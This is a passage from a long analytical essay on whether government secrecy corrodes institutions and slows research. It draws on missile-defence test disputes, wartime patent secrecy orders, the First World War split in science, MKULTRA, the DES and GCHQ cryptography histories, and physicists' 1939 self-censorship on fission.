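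Citizens could only watch rival experts make opposite claims about secret information. Kantrowitz wrote that in such a dispute it is never clear "whether politics or science is speaking". He therefore wanted the government to pay for open research on decoys alongside its secret work.

In 1985 Kantrowitz had organised a public meeting at Dartmouth College where four scientists, including the prominent critic Richard Garwin, openly questioned one another about the technical basis for the shield. To many people's surprise, they agreed on a great deal and reduced their remaining disputes to specific questions. This supports Kantrowitz's faith in open criticism, but it also suggests that secrecy had not made a sensible public debate impossible. Some of the confusion may have come from how journalists and politicians conducted the debate.

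Later investigations give Kantrowitz's example some support. The missile-defence office claimed success in five of seven flight tests. *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), a report by the US Congress's investigative arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the missile-defence office had inaccurately described some of the results of four of the seven.

In 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reported a more serious accusation by scientists from the project, that the Army had rigged a successful interception in 1984 so that Congress would keep paying for missile defence. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found no evidence that the Defense Department had deceived Congress about this test, but it did find that the Army had planned to rig two earlier tests in the same series to fool the Soviet Union. The plan did not affect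 the results of those tests.

This episode supports Kantrowitz's complaint about credibility better than his claim about corruption. Investigators found no evidence of the worst abuse. But once people knew the Army had secretly planned to fake some tests, they had good reason to doubt the others, and ten years passed before anyone checked publicly.

Outside reviewers do not always solve the problem. Fox News' *GAO* describes a 1997 test of whether a sensor could tell warheads from decoys, the question Kantrowitz had raised. GAO found that the Pentagon, its contractors and a review team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had all exaggerated the test's success. The Pentagon replied that it had since stopped using that hardware. This does not show that secrecy caused the exaggeration, because people also exaggerate the success of open projects.

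### Why secrecy can work in an emergency

Kantrowitz argued that secret projects sometimes succeed spectacularly, as the Manhattan Project did, because corruption takes time to spread. When a government creates a new organisation at the start of a war, it recruits people who learned their habits in open laboratories and universities. They may refuse to tolerate a colleague who uses secrecy to get promoted or to harm a rival agency. For a while, the organisation can hide its work from the enemy without becoming corrupt.

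He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with an old and corrupt system of secrecy. Nobody can check this, but it follows from his theory. If he was right, the success of a government's methods in wartime doesn't show that they will work for the next forty years.

Bradshaw compares secrecy to a powerful but addictive stimulant, best saved for emergencies. He points out that its benefits arrive quickly and are easy to see, while people inside the organisation may hardly notice the costs building up. Early successes persuade officials to keep the secrecy in place. Those successes may later become public and give the organisation an excellent reputation, while its current failures stay hidden.

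Temporary secrecy sometimes outlasts its purpose. *Secrecy versus Openness*, a talk on the history of the subject, quotes Teller recalling in 1981 that scientists reconsidered secrecy after the war, but classification continued. "It was our 'security,'" he said, "whether it worked or failed."

Kantrowitz never specified how long secrecy can last before the decay begins, which makes his theory hard to test. He could explain a secret project's success after four years by saying that the decay had not yet begun, and a failure after twenty by blaming the decay. A success after thirty years would be much harder for him to explain.

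### From military strength to the far future

Kantrowitz judged secrecy by its effect on a country's strength, so he counted slower technological progress as a harm. Someone who wants to delay a dangerous technology may see it as a benefit. A long-termist, for example, might be delighted if cherished errors held up a secret weapons programme for ten years. Much of what Kantrowitz says about new ideas and uncorrected errors therefore doesn't count against differential technological development, unless the secrecy also delays protective technologies.

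Bradshaw's objection rests on the other half of Kantrowitz's essay, about corruption, which gives long-termists a reason to worry even if they don't care about winning an arms race. But the objection needs more evidence than Kantrowitz offered. He tried to show that officials in a secret programme will make worse technical decisions and abuse their power. Bradshaw also needs to show that this weakens the norms of the wider society. A weapons laboratory might waste billions while the courts and newspapers continue to work well. Kantrowitz does say that corruption spreads "from person to person across society", but he mostly explains how it spreads among people who can watch one another abuse secrets, and most citizens never see inside a secret agency.

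Even if people don't copy their government's habits, they might come to distrust it. The Defense Science Board believed that excessive classification had contributed to a "credibility gap" between the government and an influential part of the public. Distrust is a different kind of damage from corruption, and it can be useful, because citizens who suspect that officials are hiding something may demand better oversight. But they may also stop believing officials who are telling the truth.

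Kantrowitz's view of history also creates a difficulty for Bradshaw. If open societies do outcompete secretive ones, a country that damages itself with secrecy will either reform or lose ground to more open countries. The decay would then tend to correct itself. It would be more likely to last if all the leading countries became secretive together, or under a world government, which would have no rivals.

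Kantrowitz's subject also differs from Bradshaw's because Kantrowitz described organisations that carry out research in secret and have budgets and careers to protect. A biologist who leaves a dangerous method out of a paper doesn't create such an organisation. Kantrowitz's argument applies much better to an agency that decides which research other people may publish. Its officials could come to cherish the belief that a harmless field is dangerous.

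Bostrom described a subtler danger that doesn't require a secret agency. He uses the term "norm hazard" for the risk that people weaken the norms of seeking and reporting the truth by allowing themselves convenient exceptions. Even a biologist who leaves a method out of a paper might contribute a little to this. The journal could reduce the damage by stating that it had removed something and why, if the reason didn't give too much away.

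Kantrowitz ended his essay with artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought each might have military uses comparable in impact to nuclear weapons, and that people would need much more openness to live with them. He reasoned that satellites and arms control treaties had helped countries live with nuclear weapons by letting them see what their rivals were doing. This is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that publishing instructions for a deadly virus would make anyone safer.

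### Companies that keep secrets

Bradshaw pointed out to Kantrowitz that private companies routinely develop products in secret, and that many are very good at it. If secrecy ruins organisations, these companies ought to be in worse shape.

He suggested several explanations, but said he knew too little economics to be confident in them. Perhaps companies do suffer, and technology would advance much faster if they were more open. Or perhaps competition keeps them honest. A phone company can hide a bad design from the public for two years, but customers will notice once they buy the phone. A secret weapon may sit unused for decades, so its builders may never face such a test.

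Competition could also protect the market without protecting each company. If secrecy slowly ruined every company over about twenty years, but new companies replaced them, customers would still get good products. But a country can't replace its intelligence service or army so easily.

Companies may also keep secrets for less time. They usually reveal a product when they sell it, and they must publish how an invention works to patent it. They can bring in outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, which may be easier to arrange than a security clearance. Another participant in the discussion replied that this last difference might result from an organisation's health rather than cause it, since managers with less to hide will be more willing to let an expert in.

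If Bradshaw's explanations are right, long secrecy is harmful mainly when nobody outside can judge the results. This is a concern for an agency whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because it has no customers and its successes are invisible. If thirty years pass without an engineered pandemic, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the agency prevented one or whether there was nothing to prevent.

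### Does the cost grow with time?

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, replied to Bradshaw that we can't work out how much secrecy to have just by listing reasons for and against it. He compared the problem to detaining psychiatric patients against their will. Nearly everyone values personal freedom and knows that doctors could abuse this power, but that doesn't settle when doctors should be allowed to use it.

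Lewis agreed that secret organisations will tend to reason worse and be more prone to corruption. He thought the argument depended on whether these problems get steadily worse. If they do, a government will eventually have to give up secrecy, and it might do better never to start. If the problems stay about the same, the benefits of secrecy could outweigh them indefinitely. Bradshaw accepted that this was probably the key uncertainty.

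Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy gives a government a benefit of 10 every year. If the secrecy has a constant cost of 4, the government gains 6 a year for as long as the secrecy lasts. But if the cost starts at 2 and grows by 10 per cent a year, it exceeds the yearly benefit after about 17 years. If the government continues, its later losses cancel all its earlier gains a little over 28 years from the start.

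| Years of secrecy | Growing cost in the latest year | Total gain if the cost is constant | Total gain if the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 48 | 57 |
| 17 | 9.2 | 102 | 89 |
| 28 | 26.2 | 168 | 12 |
| 35 | 51.1 | 210 | −192 |

For the first eight years, the growing cost is lower than the constant one. An official who reviewed the policy then would see a very successful programme, and might fall into the trap Bradshaw described by reasonably concluding that Kantrowitz was wrong.

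Secrecy can still bring a net benefit even if the harm it does grows over time. If the harm levelled off at 8, the government would still gain 2 a year. Kantrowitz's account gives some reason to expect levelling off, because corruption that spreads from person to person must slow down once most people in the organisation have picked it up. The harm would keep growing only if the corruption spread to other organisations or led people into worse abuses.

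Secrecy can also stop being worthwhile even if the institution doesn't decay, because secrets get out. The Defense Science Board guessed that even tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. If the benefit of secrecy starts at 10 and falls by 10 per cent a year, a constant harm of 4 will exceed it after about nine years. A government might replace old secrets with new ones, but then it has to keep making discoveries that its rivals have not made.

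The example also assumes that the harm ends as soon as the government ends the secrecy. Suppose instead that bad habits remain, and that the harm they do each year shrinks by only 5 per cent annually. If the government stops after 17 years, it has gained 89 but will later lose about 175. With these numbers, secrecy does more harm than good whenever the government stops, so it should never have started.

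### What would settle the disagreement

Lewis doubted that secret organisations get steadily worse. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, and many defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, and he saw no obvious sign that such organisations were much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He also mentioned DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but it is a weaker example because it has funded a lot of open research.

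He acknowledged that larger budgets could have hidden the decay, or that these organisations might have done even better with more openness. He thought people who believe in the decay should have to demonstrate it. That seems fair, but outsiders' impressions are not very strong evidence for his side either. A secret agency partly controls what outsiders learn about it, so it could look healthy for a long time while declining.

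Complaints about secrecy don't show a clear trend. In 1956 the Pentagon's Committee on Classified Information was already describing the problems as "of long standing". The Defense Science Board made similar complaints in 1970, and so did Kantrowitz in 1989. The harm may have stayed roughly constant, or each generation may have got used to a worse situation and complained about it in the same words.

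One member of the 1970 panel predicted that American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre" if current trends continued for another decade. But in 1977 the United States secretly flew its first prototype of a stealth aircraft, and by 1983 it had an operational stealth fighter. Lockheed built both at a division that had specialised in secret projects since 1943. This is the kind of late success that Bradshaw said would count against Kantrowitz. However, the prediction depended on those trends continuing, and a government falling behind in many fields could still have excelled in one.

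To separate the two views, researchers would need to compare secret and open programmes as they age. Suppose that secret programmes go 30 per cent over budget in their first decade and similar open ones go 20 per cent over. If the figures thirty years later are 50 and 40 per cent, both kinds have got worse but the gap is still 10 percentage points, as Lewis would expect. If the figures are 70 and 40 per cent, the gap has tripled, which would support Kantrowitz. Researchers could also compare how long each organisation takes to admit a serious technical mistake.

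Researchers could learn more from what happens when a government opens up an old secret programme. If the main problem was a lack of outside critics, the work should improve soon after critics can read about it, but improvement should take much longer if the staff have spent thirty years learning to hide mistakes. To test Bradshaw's further claim, they could follow people who leave secret agencies for open ones and see whether their new colleagues become less candid.

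Even with good records, researchers could misjudge whether secrecy corrodes institutions. Governments sometimes close their worst agencies, so those that survive for forty years may be unusually healthy. Older agencies may also take on harder projects, which would make their performance look worse for reasons unrelated to secrecy. And officials who classified a failure because it was embarrassing may have written down very little about it.

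Kantrowitz knew his case needed more evidence. "I'd like to know the history of secrecy better," he told Reason at 75. He expected that history to contain many more scandals like Iran-Contra, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. A list of scandals would help show that secrecy is harmful, but Lewis already agreed with that. To answer him, Kantrowitz would also have needed to show that the same organisations behaved better when they were young.

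## What happens to research when it is made secret?

Lewis wanted evidence that the harm from secrecy grows over time. Nobody has measured corruption spreading through a secret organisation, but economists have measured what secrecy and isolation do to invention, and political scientists have studied how researchers and their managers behave when they can hide things from each other. Their work gives good evidence that secrecy does harm, some evidence that it can be useful, and almost none that the harm grows.

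### Wartime patents

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for some years, in return for publishing how it works. In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to issue secrecy orders whenever publishing an invention might harm national defence. An inventor who received one got no patent, could not describe the invention to anyone without permission, and had no right of appeal. A year later Congress raised the maximum penalty for disobeying to two years in prison.

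Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that officials issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, on roughly one in every 25 applications. They covered radar, synthetic rubber and much else. Patent examiners referred applications to reviewers from four agencies. Any one agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to end it, and an official at the time admitted that they tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Most orders therefore lasted until the war ended. The Patent Office lifted nearly all of them together on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

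Gross first examined how the orders affected firms and other patent holders that had patented before 1940 and received at least one order during the war. Some had only a few of their wartime applications made secret, while others had nearly all. If secrecy discouraged invention, the second group's patenting should have fallen relative to the first group's after the war, compared with before it. The two groups had followed similar trends in the 1930s, which makes the comparison more convincing.

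Gross found that going from almost no secret applications in a field to all of them lowered a firm's chance of filing any patent in that field by about 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the chance fell by 67, 65 and 40 points. He found no clear effect on firms that held research contracts with the government's wartime science agency, probably because they still had a customer. Other firms had spent money on inventions they could neither sell nor protect.

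A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing but keeping the results to itself. Gross doubts that this explains his findings, because large firms are usually the most willing to replace patents with trade secrets, and here the small firms reacted most. This evidence is indirect. Even if he is wrong and the firms kept inventing, the public lost access to the results. In August 1945, some of the officials who ran the programme already worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work.

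### What later inventors missed

Gross also checked whether later patents cited the secret ones, to test whether secrecy had held back other inventors. He could not simply compare secret inventions with public ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. Patents that had been secret eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

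The mass lifting of the orders helped him work around this. An application from the summer of 1940 might have spent five years in secrecy, while one from the spring of 1945 spent only a few months. The table gives his estimates for firms without wartime research contracts. The second column shows how much longer secret applications in general waited for a patent than others in the same field. The last column compares secret applications with ones that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict.

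| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent | Difference in the chance that a later patent cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points |

Inventors were more likely to build on an invention that was kept secret briefly than on a comparable public one, as we would expect if officials chose important inventions to keep secret. They were less likely to build on an invention that was kept secret for a long time. The difference between 1940 and 1945 is about 13 points.

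Two checks support Gross's reading. The pattern doesn't appear for applications that officials considered making secret but left public, or in firms' citations of their own earlier patents, since a firm always knows about its own secret inventions. But he found no effect for firms with research contracts, which could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and no clear effect when he combined all the firms.

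The table also gives no sign that each extra year of secrecy does more damage than the year before. If it did, the longest waits should show disproportionately large damage. The waits for 1940 and 1942 differ by 1.2 years and their estimates by 4.8 points, while the waits for 1942 and 1945 differ by 1.1 years and their estimates by 8.1 points. The estimates are too imprecise to show that each extra year does less damage.

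The loss to later inventors was also temporary. Inventors who applied for patents three or four years after a long-secret invention were less likely to cite it, but the difference faded among later applicants. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that people did not forget whole lines of work.

Gross's evidence on commercial use comes from the product catalogues of a single company, Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. He searched them for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Customers may have lost little, since another company could have been selling something that did the same job.

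### Did the secrets stay secret?

Gross also tested this by tracking words that were new to patent titles, such as "radar", which first appeared in the title of an application from March 1942. He measured how often these words appeared in other patents and in the millions of books that Google has scanned. Words from secret titles did not become more common relative to words from public ones until 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. Their use then jumped and stayed high.

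This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print. It is weaker evidence that they stayed hidden from enemy governments, because a spy who stole a radar design would not publish it. The orders also weren't the only protection, since the military classified its own work at the same time.

These results are partly encouraging for someone who wants to slow a dangerous technology. Officials hid thousands of inventions for years, and other people built on them more slowly. But the officials did not control how far the slowdown reached, and 15 years after the war firms were still avoiding the affected fields, including some, such as synthetic rubber, that nobody wanted to delay. Even so, total invention may not have suffered much. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, though Gross had no good way to tell how fast they would have grown without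 the orders.

The firms' long reaction is weak evidence of the lasting damage that Bradshaw feared, because it did not grow and was smaller by the late 1950s. Congress also replaced the wartime power with a permanent one in 1951, so firms may have been reacting sensibly to a risk that still existed. Gross measured how people respond to losing money. He had no data on whether engineers in secret projects became less honest about their mistakes, or whether officials used secrecy to protect themselves, so his study provides little evidence about norms.

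### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War cut scientists off from much of the research they relied on, without anyone having to classify it. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the effects of this split between the Allies, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers until 1926, so the split lasted about twelve years.

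Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard, where librarians stamped each journal on arrival. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

Iaria and his co-authors collected papers from 160 leading journals and compared how often scientists cited recent research from their own country, from allied countries and from the enemy camp. After 1914 the enemy's share of citations fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share. They describe this as a fall of about 85 per cent, but part of that fall comes from scientists citing their compatriots more. Since the three shares add up to nearly 100 per cent, the enemy's share itself must have fallen by about 12 points, a drop of a little under half.

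Most scientists who didn't cite the enemy's new papers probably hadn't seen them. Patriotism would probably have reduced citations of the enemy's pre-war papers too, but scientists went on citing those about as much as before. The two camps' research topics also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues used software to measure how similar paper titles were, and found that similarity between enemy camps fell by about half a standard deviation relative to similarity between compatriots.

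To find out whether this harmed science, they compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists depended heavily on research from Germany, which led the world in biochemistry, while American biologists depended on it much less. The estimates imply that after 1914 the number of papers American biochemists published each year fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists' output. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The harm was greatest among the most productive scientists.

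War disrupts science in many other ways, but the comparison controls for many of them. American biochemists and biologists lived in the same country and faced the same shortages. Scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at unusual rates, according to obituaries. Leaving out chemists, who had done the most work on weapons, barely changed the results.

Secrecy would probably do this kind of harm mainly to outsiders, because a scientist in a secret laboratory can usually read open journals, but scientists outside can't read her work. It may also be hard to control which outsiders are harmed. If a government classified a line of virus research because it was dangerous, the best vaccine researchers might lose the most, because they would have made the best use of it.

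The harm doesn't seem to have grown during the twelve years. The fall in citations to the enemy camp was about 22 points during the war, 25 during the boycott and 19 in the years after it. By 1930 paper titles were about as similar as before the war.

Scientists' willingness to work together also recovered sooner than people might have expected in 1914. That year, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Allied mathematicians invited no Germans to their international congresses in 1920 and 1924. But in 1928, two years after the boycott ended, Germany sent 106 mathematicians to the congress in Bologna, more than any country except the host, Italy. Scientists had openly abandoned the norm of cooperation, and it returned within a few years of their deciding to restore it. It may be harder to restore a norm that people have secretly broken while claiming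 to uphold it.

### Why managers may choose not to look

Kantrowitz thought that secrecy makes it harder to get a new idea past a sceptical boss, because an engineer can't first win support from outside. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues that secrecy can make this easier, because the engineer may be able to hide her first tests from her boss too. The paper calls this internal secrecy. Agencies that keep secrets from foreign rivals usually practise it, since a spy or a leaker can reveal less if fewer colleagues know the details.

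The model has a researcher and a manager. A new idea needs a pilot study, and if the pilot goes well, somebody has to approve using the idea in the field. Either step can cause political damage, such as a scandal over wasted money or unethical experiments. Whoever authorises a step suffers the full damage, and the other person suffers a fraction of it because they work in the same place.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The researcher and the manager want the same thing. A pilot has a 10 per cent chance of showing that the idea works, and a working device would be worth 100 to each of them. Authorising the pilot costs 8, authorising the device costs 40, and the bystander bears a quarter of each cost.

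If the manager approves the pilot openly, he has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 60, which is worth 6, but he pays 8, so he refuses. If the researcher runs the pilot secretly, she pays the 8 herself. But she knows that the manager will take responsibility for the device if the pilot succeeds, so her share of the cost of that responsibility would be only 10. A 10 per cent chance of gaining 90 is worth 9, so she comes out 1 ahead. The manager comes out 4 ahead, because he still has a prospect worth 6 and his share of the pilot's cost is only 2.

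Now suppose the manager could find out what the researcher was doing without effort or expense. If he looked, he would have to approve the pilot and lose 2, or stop it and gain nothing. So he chooses not to look, even though he suspects that she is doing something he would have to forbid. This is the most surprising result in the paper, because theories of management usually assume that bosses fail to supervise people when supervision is difficult or expensive.

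The researcher could lie about her results. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that the system works only if she is what they call an unscrupulous patriot, who cares little about the ethical or political downsides of the research but would hate to give her country a device that failed. They also expect secret agencies to reject more ideas after testing them, because secrecy lets managers test many ideas they would refuse to test openly. The few that survive should include some very important inventions.

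Legislators could change these incentives by holding people responsible for what their colleagues do. In the example, if bystanders bore more than half of each cost, the researcher would no longer gain from the secret pilot. Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Congress might leave things as they are because it may want the inventions too, and because closer supervision would spread secrets to more people, some of whom might leak them.

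### A spy satellite and a mind-control programme

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, began in the US Air Force under another name. It was classified, but the researchers could not hide it from their superiors. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, prohibited anyone from building even a mock-up without his approval. He refused to fund serious development because nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, he was under pressure to avoid wasteful spending, and the government had promised to use space for peaceful purposes.

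Some of the people involved had worked with the CIA on the U-2 spy plane. They proposed to cancel the spy satellite project publicly, announce a scientific satellite in its place, and secretly restart the project under the CIA, whose director could spend money without explaining what it was for. President Eisenhower approved the new project, reportedly with a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. After more than a year of failed launches, a CORONA satellite returned its first film of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The photographs from that mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined.

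Joseph and Poznansky treat the Air Force's refusal as evidence of what would have happened without internal secrecy. But in October 1957, before Eisenhower gave his approval, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which showed that satellites worked and made Americans much keener to have one. The Air Force might then have changed its mind too. Eisenhower also knew about the project, and the secrecy may have mattered more for keeping Congress out.

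MKULTRA fits the model better. In the early 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, authorised MKULTRA as a research programme under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb and exempted its $300,000 budget from the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. In San Francisco, sex workers brought men to a CIA safe house, where officers drugged the men and watched them.

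Within the first year, Dulles had good reason to look more closely at the experiments. Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, fell to his death from a hotel window after the team secretly drugged him. Internal investigators criticised the lack of precautions. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a letter about his "poor judgment", but it did not harm Gottlieb's career, and the experiments continued. One senior official had warned that a formal reprimand would dampen the staff's "initiative and enthusiasm".

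The programme lasted about ten years. Gottlieb eventually concluded, as an unscrupulous patriot would, that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. In 1973 he destroyed the files on the spoken order of Richard Helms, then head of the CIA. When victims' families later sued, a court allowed a case against Gottlieb but not one against Helms, because nobody alleged that Helms had been directly involved in the drugging. The burdens were distributed much as the model predicts.

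The evidence about motives is weaker. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his superiors. Much of the evidence that they didn't know comes from accounts they gave after the scandal broke, when they had strong reason to deny knowing. The missing files might have contradicted those accounts.

The model describes a single decision, so it can't show whether secrecy gets more harmful as an organisation ages. MKULTRA gives Kantrowitz's theory some support, because the staff could see after Olson's death that serious abuse went almost unpunished. But the abuse doesn't seem to have taken decades to develop, which is a problem for the theory. Kantrowitz thought that new secret organisations behave well at first because their staff bring good habits from open ones, yet the CIA was only six years old when MKULTRA began, and Gottlieb was a scientist with no background in intelligence.

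The most worrying possibility for differential technological development is that secrecy intended to delay a technology could lead to riskier research on it. A government might classify experiments on deadly viruses to keep the methods from terrorists. Its own scientists could then try experiments that no open laboratory would permit, while their managers deliberately avoided asking about them. MKULTRA began partly because officials wanted to protect American agents from techniques they thought their enemies had.

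### Cryptography in secret and in public

Cryptographers have worked on the same problems in secret agencies and in open universities, so we can compare secret research with open research. The field was once highly secret. Gross found that officials imposed secrecy on about 45 per cent of the cryptography patent applications filed between 1939 and 1945. Two wartime applications stayed secret until 2000.

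In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). During this work, its researchers discovered a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. In a weak cipher some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use these to work out parts of the key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which already knew the method, asked IBM to keep it secret because it would work against many other ciphers.

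IBM chose the tables inside the encryption standard DES to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis, but could not say so. Outsiders saw unexplained tables that the NSA had reviewed, and some suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own discovery of the attack and found that DES resisted it remarkably well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it twenty years earlier. The secret lasted about 16 years, and DES users were safer during that time because the designers knew about the attack.

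The NSA had pressed for a short key, and DES ended up with a 56-bit key, which has about 72 million billion possible values. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University warned that a machine costing $20 million could try them all in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Outside critics were right about the key length, which they could examine, but wrong about the tables, whose purpose was secret. Kantrowitz complained of similar confusion in the debate over missile defence.

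Public-key cryptography is a better example of what secrecy can waste. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate safely. With a public-key system, anyone can lock a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can unlock it. James Ellis, of the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, saw that this was possible by 1970. Two of his colleagues then found practical methods, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson soon afterwards.

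GCHQ made little use of these discoveries. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT devised essentially the same method as Cocks. Companies later used it to protect online shopping and banking. GCHQ revealed its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Secrecy was only one reason for the delay. Computers were slow and expensive in 1973, and a spy agency could send its keys by courier, so it needed the invention much less than an online shop would. But people outside GCHQ couldn't suggest other uses for an invention they didn't know existed. If the open researchers had taken another twenty years to invent it, the public would probably have waited that long too.

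The open researchers also had to overcome some official resistance. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing work on cryptography might break the law on exporting weapons. The agency said he had written on his own behalf. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after he and his university protested. The NSA's director then argued publicly that open research could harm national security. In the early 1980s some researchers agreed to let the agency comment on their papers before publication.

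The NSA's fears were reasonable, since strong public ciphers do make spying harder. Someone who regarded strong encryption as dangerous would say that GCHQ was right to keep quiet, while someone who regarded it as protective would say that GCHQ delayed a defence for several years. To judge whether the secrecy did harm, we have to decide whether encryption is dangerous or protective, which is the kind of classification Nielsen found so difficult.

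By the end of the century, the American government was relying on open criticism. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for DES, and they spent the next few years trying to break one another's designs in public. The government chose a Belgian cipher in 2000, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for protecting top-secret information. The open researchers could have caught up with the secret agencies because their numbers grew, from very few in 1973 to thousands by 2000. Their success therefore doesn't show that the agencies had declined since the 1970s, though Kantrowitz would expect them to have.

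## What did nuclear secrecy achieve, and what did it do to accountability?

American nuclear secrecy began in 1939 with a few worried physicists and is now a permanent part of the government. It has lasted long enough to be a good test of Bradshaw's worry, and officials have opened many of the records.

### The physicists' agreement

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to keep quiet about this possibility. Enrico Fermi's response was "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

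By March their experiments at Columbia University suggested that each split released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem just about possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to accept a majority decision, and the group asked a journal to delay publishing their papers. Szilard and his friends then persuaded leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal to join them. Niels Bohr also joined, though he doubted that a bomb would work or that anyone could keep the secret. Under the plan, physicists would send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them unpublished while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged the manuscripts privately.

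Frédéric Joliot, who led the French team, refused. He believed in open science, and he feared that rivals would publish first and make it harder for him to raise money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that papers circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans. The request came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

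In April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when German troops were overrunning France. Without government involvement, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which decided what the journals could print. He promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would still get credit.

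One of the withheld papers pointed to plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. But two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, had already published the first step because they had not seen its connection with weapons. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on the subject and wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

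### Did it slow Germany?

Weart thought one withheld result might have changed the course of the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, looked suitable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish this. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard, and the result went unpublished. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

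*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt that Fermi's result would have made much difference. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German work, had already predicted about the same value for carbon. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He overestimated the graphite's absorption by about a fifth, but even the corrected figure is nearly twice that of the graphite the Americans eventually used. The Americans had found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, whereas Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

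Another German physicist reported the boron in the graphite in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it accepted that the graphite had been impure but concluded that making it purer was practically impossible. If the Germans had known Fermi's number in 1940, they might have looked harder for pure graphite, but they would still have needed the coke to make it.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of Szilard, concludes that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", though Germany was far behind for other reasons. This seems fair, because Szilard could not have known about German coke supplies in 1940 and his precaution delayed only a few papers.

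### Secrets inside the Manhattan Project

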